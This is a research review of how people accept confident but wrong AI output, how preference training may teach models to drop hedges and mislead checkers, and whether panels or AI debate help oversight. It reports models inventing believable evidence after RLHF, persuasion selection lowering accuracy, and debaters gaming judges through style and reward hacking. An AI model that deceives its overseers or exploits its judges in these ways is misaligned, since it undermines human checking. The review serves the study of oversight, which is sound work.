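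The list of five seems to have been the most misleading format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. But the model's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in this format, compared with five for the diagnosis alone and four for step-by-step reasoning, so the formats did not all contain the same errors, and some errors may have been more tempting than others. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they used only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this excluded many of the cases where the advice could have mattered most.

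In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then with ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning as well. The list helped less experienced doctors but made no significant difference to specialists, who already did well. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

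Yu and colleagues called the model's output "biased" when its list of diagnoses left out the correct one. The odds that a doctor's answer would fail to improve were about 46 times as high with a biased list, and about 54 times as high once the doctor had also seen the reasoning. These estimates are extremely uncertain, and the range for the first runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

These odds do not show that the model misled anyone. Yu and colleagues counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a list that omits the correct diagnosis can hardly help a doctor who doesn't already know it. Doctors also rated the incomplete lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that they had noticed the omission.

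### Cardiologists who made fewer errors with AI

Experts may be better at catching a model's mistakes when they have the original evidence in front of them. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess 107 real patients' records for inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. Specialists judged the assessments without knowing which had involved AI. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

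The cardiologists reported no hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 91.6% of AMIE's outputs and a clinically significant one in 6.5%. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee the model identify most of its hallucinations. Their data cannot establish this, because only the cardiologists counted hallucinations, and any they missed would have been recorded as absent.

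The specialists' judgements are better evidence, because the specialists would have counted any AI error that a cardiologist copied into an assessment. Their judgements suggest that AMIE prevented more errors than it caused. The cardiologists also had the raw scans and test results, and could question AMIE about anything that looked wrong. When one cardiologist asked about a heart abnormality that AMIE had falsely reported, AMIE corrected the error.

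### Do early mistakes put checkers on their guard?

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have made them less careful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how much such first impressions matter in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), though with 2,784 online workers rather than professionals. The workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the rest. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

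The early errors did not meaningfully change how people handled the later figures. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers either already had firm views about AI or judged each figure afresh. The workers apparently got no feedback, so it is also possible that many did not realise the first three figures were wrong. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also failed to adjust to a bad advisor when nobody told them which answers were right.

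People's attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, did predict how well they checked. Those who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through and were less accurate than sceptics, who also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject them. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the attitude survey. The researchers also did not try to change anyone's attitude, so sceptics may have differed in other ways.

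Workers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures than the others, seemingly because of the extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference.

What workers knew may have been the main limit on which errors they caught. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. More care would probably not have been enough to catch these, but someone trained in emissions reporting might have found them easy to spot.

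### Is fluent advice harder to resist than a bare suggestion?

Language models usually give advice in confident prose, while older diagnostic aids mostly gave a category, a number or a mark on an image. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. But automation bias can be strong without fluent language. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw only a category and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image), and most of them still chose the wrong category when the suggestion was wrong.

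Spitzer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether more fluent text makes AI errors more persuasive. GPT-4's outputs averaged 63 words when it gave the diagnosis alone and 189 when it reasoned step by step, yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at almost the same rate. But the shorter outputs were also in GPT-4's usual prose, so the experiment had no bare suggestion to compare with. The longer outputs also contained more reasoning, which may have helped radiologists notice some errors while the fluent language hid others.

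The result differs from what Steyvers and colleagues found with lay people, who thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer. Radiologists can check an explanation against the scan, so they may have less need to judge it by its length. This is only a possible reason for the difference, because nobody has compared how doctors and lay people respond to the same medical advice.

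Visual explanations such as heatmaps can also help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study in which heatmaps reduced the share of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. Senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six of the cases the researchers had manipulated. Heatmaps don't fully protect against bias, since Dratsch's radiologists had them too.

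In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors read the reasoning of an OpenAI model and ranked its final answers against others. They ranked its answer first 57.7% of the time when they preferred its reasoning, and 2.0% of the time when they rejected it. They sometimes trusted wrong answers and distrusted right ones. But good reasoning often leads to good answers, so the rankings do not show that doctors were responding to how the reasoning was written. To test this, researchers would need to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis alone, with clumsily written reasons, and with the same reasons written fluently.

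## Does training on human approval teach models to sound convincing?

Language models write fluent, assured prose partly because developers train them on the verdicts of people who checked earlier answers. If those checkers favoured answers that sounded sure, the training may have taught models to sound sure. There is fairly good evidence that it discouraged hedging, which both raters and reward models have penalised. It is less clear whether such training also makes wrong answers more convincing. The best-known experiment found a large effect, but its training setup had serious faults.

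### How a rater's preference reaches the model

In RLHF, raters usually read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the raters' choices.

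Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the reward model's error on one pair of answers, which training tries to make small:

error = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into the predicted chance that a rater would choose the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The formula uses only the raters' choices, not their reasons. If raters choose confident-sounding answers more often than accuracy would justify, a reward model can predict their choices better by giving points for sounding confident.

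An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose raters choose between answers A and B according to this rule:

log(chance that A wins ÷ chance that B wins) = *a* × (difference in correctness) + *b* × (difference in confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. If A is confident but wrong and B is hedged but correct, the right-hand side is *b* − *a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, that is −0.5, and the wrong answer wins 38% of comparisons. If raters can hardly check the answers, correctness influences their choices less, so *a* is smaller. With *a* = 0.2 and the same *b*, the wrong answer wins 57%.

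A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would give the following scores, taking a hedged wrong answer as zero.

| | Raters who can check a little (*a* = 1) | Raters who can hardly check (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Hedged and right | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 0 |

The first group of raters always scores right answers higher than wrong ones, but both groups give a confident answer an extra half point, whether or not it is right. A model that can't work out the right answer can still score higher by dropping the hedge, so training could remove hedges even if raters usually chose the right answer. Training also pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, so a mild preference among raters could, if training went far enough, produce a model that hardly hedges at all. Extra citations could earn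 reward in the same way, since Search Arena's users tended to vote for answers with more of them.

### Do raters and reward models penalise hedging?

Hosking and colleagues' annotators tended to rate more assertive answers as higher quality, but nobody trained a model on those ratings. Zhou and colleagues looked at four collections of comparisons, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train a public reward model. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%).

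When the researchers compared the texts in pairs, hedged texts won less often than plain or emphatic ones, and plain texts won slightly more often than emphatic ones. So the raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked emphasis. This fits the experiments in which people relied on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones. "Confidence" in the invented example is therefore best understood as a lack of hedging.

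The differences are small and don't prove that raters disliked the hedges. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may also have been worse.

The reward model's preference was much stronger than the raters' slight one. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. If these scores work as the formula implies, a plain opening would beat a doubtful one more than 99% of the time. But these openings contained no answer, and the preference may be weaker for complete replies.

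When researchers asked older GPT-3 models to indicate their certainty, the original model and a version trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than emphasis. The version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) expressed emphasis more often than doubt. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal, but its developers had used both example answers and RLHF, so either could be responsible.

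Leng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of reward models by attaching either a high (7 to 10) or a low (0 to 3) confidence score to the same answer. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair.

Raters may not have taught this preference directly, because the comparisons used to train reward models seldom include confidence scores. The reward models may have extended the raters' dislike of hedging to low scores, or they may have associated high numbers with good answers.

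Leng and colleagues also had two language models answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence in each answer, both before and after training on preferences. Their confidence scores varied widely before the training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

### Wrong answers that more people accepted

A model that drops its hedges may be easier to believe, but these studies did not test whether people accepted more of its errors. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge the outputs of small language models from before and after RLHF. The checkers did not know which version had produced each output, and they had three minutes for a question about a long passage or ten minutes for a program.

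For the passages, the researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the checkers' habit of writing a few simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as different checkers' verdicts correlated with each other.

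The table shows how the checkers' verdicts changed after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
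| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but checkers approved them more often. In the first case, checkers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Since about half the answers were right, they must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. So training the models made checkers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as readier to accept answers in general.

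Checkers tried about as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the version trained on human approval invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently, which made its answers harder to fault. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and the checker gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

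The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which pushed checkers to rely on their own tests. In one case, its wrong program passed all the checkers' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

The experiment therefore shows more than one way to make an error convincing, and it does not isolate the effect of tone. Confident wording can hardly explain the programming result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled checkers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

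### Faults in the training setup

Chandna and colleagues examined the code behind this experiment and found that the training had made it nearly impossible for the passage model to learn to answer correctly. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and their check with GPT-4o found that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models saw only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage, so they could judge only how plausible the argument sounded.

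When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could take in the full passages. They also gave the reward model the passages and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Missing text explains much of the difference. When the researchers kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it did little better than guess after training. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as reward rose. This time accuracy did not fall, so the other changes must have mattered too.

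For programming, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, so this remains a possible explanation.

Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long passage either. This defence has some merit, since a reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of a rater who can hardly check. In the invented example's terms, it gives correctness almost no weight (*a* is close to zero). The experiment may show what happens under those conditions, but the team presented it as a test of ordinary RLHF, and developers would normally try not to hide the passage from the model that has to answer.

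The replication doesn't settle whether ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human checkers. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and those could be easier or harder to spot than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback in general creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they question how strong the effect is when companies train on paid annotators' judgements.

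### Tests that reward guessing

Models could become overconfident even if no rater cared about tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of scoring AI systems encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better choice. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score it below an answer that contained invented facts.

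In another invented example, two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it does not know the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

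The model that guesses ranks higher under the usual scoring, although it makes 30 false statements and the other makes none. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 3 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so it should output "I don't know" instead.

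This argument is a better explanation of why a model might guess than of why the guess would sound sure. On a multiple-choice test that records only the chosen option, "probably B" would earn the same mark as "B". Kalai and colleagues support their argument about incentives with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks rather than by training models under different scoring rules.

They also argue that models start making false statements while learning to predict text, before developers collect any human approval. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. On this account, later training is at fault only for not teaching the model to express doubt instead.

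*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes models' confident fabrications both to this kind of scoring and to reward models that reflect annotators' preference for fluent, confident answers. The two explanations are compatible. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with only one of the two incentives.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

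A developer could also reward persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of three experiments in which nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with AI systems. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the AI argued for an assigned position.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. Unlike RLHF, this method did not retrain the language model itself.

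With two Llama models, selecting replies in this way increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A language model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

Another method did retrain the models, by having them imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. So accuracy fell when the researchers selected for persuasion, but training on persuasive conversations did not lower it.

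The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and across the experiments, the AI was more persuasive when it made more of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Errors may therefore have increased because the AI was making more factual claims than it could get right.

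This suggests that rewarding persuasion could make a model less accurate even if people don't find false statements especially persuasive, as long as they respond to the amount of apparent evidence. But the participants were judging political opinions, and raters who compare factual answers may respond differently.

Companies' own training may have much larger effects. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not disclose everything that changed in training between the two versions, so it is unclear whether training on human approval contributed to these differences.

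### Rewards for well-matched confidence

Training on preferences does not have to make models less accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but worse at judging their own accuracy.

Leng and colleagues tried to keep the gain in accuracy while correcting the confidence. Their first method retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with high and low confidence scores. The reward model learns to give more reward to the copy with the high score when raters chose the answer, and to the copy with the low score when they rejected it.

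Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It first scores the answer without the stated confidence, then compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the recent average is 1. An answer that scores 0.5 gets an adjusted reward of 0.1 if the model's stated confidence was 90%, and 0.9 if it was 10%. An answer that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.1 at 10%. Higher confidence therefore raises the adjusted reward only when the answer is better than average.

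The researchers tested both methods on two small models with six sets of questions, including school mathematics and science. Compared with ordinary RLHF, both methods reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the models stayed about as accurate or improved. On the mathematics questions, the first method narrowed one model's gap by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. These results are for numerical confidence scores, so the models may not hedge any more often in ordinary prose.

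Both methods also depend on raters to judge which answers are good. Neither needs anyone to supply the correct answers, which makes them cheap to use. But if raters choose a convincing wrong answer over a hedged right one, the first method will teach the reward model to favour high confidence in the wrong answer.

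## Do groups of checkers or debating AIs reduce the effect?

A developer could try to catch convincing wrong answers by using more raters or by having a second AI argue the opposite. More raters help only if they make different mistakes, and a persuasive answer tends to push them all toward the same mistake. In experiments, human judges have generally done better after hearing two opposing AIs than after hearing a single AI that was wrong half the time, but the gains were modest and a persuasive style still swayed the judges' verdicts.

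### Why nine checkers can do better or worse than one

Suppose nine people judge an answer without conferring, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is about 90%. To calculate this, add up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine people are right. The chance that exactly *k* people are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine.

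If a persuasive answer lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the same calculation gives the majority only a 27% chance. A larger group does even worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever way its members lean. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet for two conditions that majority voting needs to work: each person must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

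The last column of the table shows what happens when only some answers are persuasive. Each checker is right about 80% of the time on three quarters of the answers and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Checkers | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | 80% on most answers, 40% on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 79% |

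Individual checkers have the same average accuracy in the first and last columns, but a group of nine reaches 90% in the first and 80% in the last. In the last column, the accuracy of very large groups would fall toward 75%, because they would be right about nearly all the ordinary answers and wrong about nearly all the persuasive ones. A company that measured only its raters' average accuracy could not tell which kind of group it had.

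An accuracy of 40% is plausible, since checkers in one part of Wen and colleagues' experiment were right only 41.5% of the time after the model's training.

A shared AI advisor doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time and their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time. Independent errors would have brought the votes to 75.6%, so people shared some errors even without AI. When participants had AI help during the diagnoses but not in training, individual accuracy rose to 75.5% and majority accuracy to 82.6%, close to the 84.9% expected from independent errors. The AI may have corrected mistakes that most people would have made on their own.

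Seeing other people's answers can also produce shared errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 people in a forecasting tournament. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. The teams may not have been assigned at random, so teammates could have been similar to begin with.

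Keeping raters apart would not make their verdicts independent if they all asked the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes many people privately consulting one authoritative source as a new form of social influence.

### A group's verdict as a test of deception

Some proposals use human judgement to test whether an AI has deceived people. Tarsney's, for example, takes people's informed beliefs as the standard. A large panel cancels out individual mistakes, but not the errors that the AI's answer causes.

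If the nine evaluators are each right only 40% of the time, they would clear the deceptive answer 73% of the time, and a panel of 25 would clear it 85% of the time. The test would therefore fail most often on the most persuasive deception, and a larger panel would make a wrong verdict look more reliable.

For the test to work, evaluators must err for different reasons. Suppose five of the nine check the claim against sources without reading the AI's prose and are 70% accurate, while the other four read it and are only 40% accurate. The majority is then right 67% of the time, slightly less often than one evaluator who hasn't read the prose. If only the first five voted, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Adding evaluators with different methods or knowledge may help more than adding people who all read the same persuasive answer.

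Tarsney's measurement could have a similar problem if the same people read the AI's output before studying the evidence, since the output might affect what they look for. A separate group that never saw the output could set the standard instead. But both groups might still share a mistake that is common in public sources.

Evaluators also can't rely on a general sense of when someone is lying. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* reports that players of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, correctly judged whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time, but would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message.

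### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the side with the right answer an advantage. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. Consultancy resembles advice from a single confident source, except that an ordinary chatbot isn't assigned an answer to defend.

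*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for more capable AI debaters. Most were students on New York University's debate team. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, and could show the judge short quotations from the stories. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

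Later experiments measured judges' beliefs both before and after the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave 68 people arguments from GPT-4o and asked them to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used arguments from Claude Opus 4.5 on scientific topics that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

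| | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04), though Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the project and the debaters changed over time. With GPT-4, the two methods showed no detectable difference, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

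In Carro and colleagues' study, judges improved clearly from a low start, but they may not have ended up better than guessing. With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of 50%. The people who heard a consultant started about ten points higher, and the gap between the two groups' final accuracy could easily be chance. People who began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist, improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, so most still chose the wrong answer.

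### How often is the lone advisor wrong?

In Rahman and colleagues' study, people ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who argued for the right answer and 63% of those who argued for the wrong one. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing a consultant argue against it. After a debate, people chose the wrong answer in 30% of sessions.

Debate cut the share of wrong answers people accepted from 63% to 30%, but it raised the share of right answers they rejected from 16% to 30%. It did better overall because the consultants were wrong about half the time. People would do as well with a consultant as with debate if the consultant was right about 70% of the time and they still accepted right and wrong advice at these rates. For a system that is usually right, adding a second AI that always argues the other side could cause more mistakes than it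 prevents.

Consultants also made people surer without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. Rahman and colleagues found that the average squared gap between people's confidence and whether they were right was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would have had a gap of 0.25, which is smaller than the gap for people who heard a consultant.

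The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used shows a similar cost:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with human consultants. The penalty for extra rounds explains most of the gap between the consultancy judges' score and −1. Without that penalty, they would still have scored about the same as someone who always answered 50%, although they were right 74% of the time. This is because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes: a judge who gives the right answer a 5% chance loses 4.3 points.

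### Votes and discussions among human judges

Few experiments have studied groups of people judging AI answers. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence, but their groups judged debates rather than single answers, and the groups that voted never met. The researchers formed these 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Majority votes based on the answers people gave before the debate were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the answers they gave after it.

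Most of that gain came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate, so voting added roughly four points. Three independent judges with this accuracy would gain about the same amount by voting, although the sample is too small to rule out shared errors. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%, because two more groups got the answer right.

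In another condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. About as many people abandoned a right answer as adopted one. When one person discussed the debate with two AIs that argued for opposite answers, confidence also rose without a significant gain in accuracy.

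Discussion may be more useful on other tasks. *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) describes earlier work in which groups were 10% to 15% more accurate than individuals at detecting machine-written text. In that task, someone who notices an odd phrase can point it out to the others. Discussion may help less with a question about supersonic aviation if nobody in the group knows the subject.

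Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges support using varied panels. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the different models may not explain the whole effect.

None of these tests shows whether a group of people resists a persuasive wrong answer better than one person does. To find out, researchers could show the same answers to groups whose members vote separately, groups that discuss the answers, and people who judge alone. Some group members could check sources while others see only the prose.

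### Why might an opponent help?

An opponent can supply evidence that a lone advisor would leave out. It can also remove the advantage of sounding sure, because tone doesn't help the judge choose between two sides that sound equally sure. In that case, only correctness would affect the choices of the hypothetical raters in the discussion of RLHF, who gave it a weight of *a*.

| | Right answer hedged, wrong one confident | Both confident |
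|---|---|---|
| Raters who can check a little (*a* = 1) | Right answer wins 62% | Right answer wins 73% |
| Raters who can hardly check (*a* = 0.2) | Right answer wins 43% | Right answer wins 55% |

Matching the tone helps both groups by about 12 points, but the second group still does barely better than guessing. To do much better, those raters need evidence that helps them tell which answer is right, in other words, a larger *a*.

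The experiments fit this account, though none of them varied the two sides' tone separately from their evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could have quoted that evidence. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much of the story per round as human debaters did, often repeated themselves and responded less well to each other's arguments. An opponent that adds little evidence may therefore not help the judge much, even if it sounds as confident as the other side.

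Disagreement may also help by showing people that the question isn't settled. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. People relied too much on the advice when the panel largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve it further.

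### When debate fails

The side with the right answer can lose because it argues badly. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. These shares come from only about 25 debates, and some debates could count towards more than one of them.

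Better debaters would miss less evidence, but the dishonest side would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have succeeded partly because dishonest debaters gave up too easily or never found the strongest way to mislead them.

Style can also sway people even when they read an opponent's reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, they had a language model rewrite one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on a first impression, and left the other side's text unchanged. These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

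The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 points for fallacies and jargon to 11 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may also be higher than in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it.

People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants identified it. They were asked after giving their verdict, so some may have noticed the style because they already disagreed with that side.

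Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be an advantage, but that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the two pairs of stories may instead have differed in difficulty. By contrast, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

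The debaters in these experiments were told what to argue but not trained to win. Training could make the problem worse, since rewarding a debater for winning can reinforce whatever sways the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models with an AI judge, describes exploitation of the judge as the default outcome unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain a subtle error.

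## What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones that sound right?

Remedies seem to work best when they lead people to evidence they can compare with the answer. Hedges, warnings and enforced pauses can do this, but they can also just make people accept fewer answers, including right ones. When the false acceptance rate falls, we therefore also need to consider d′, which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones.

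### "I'm not sure, but"

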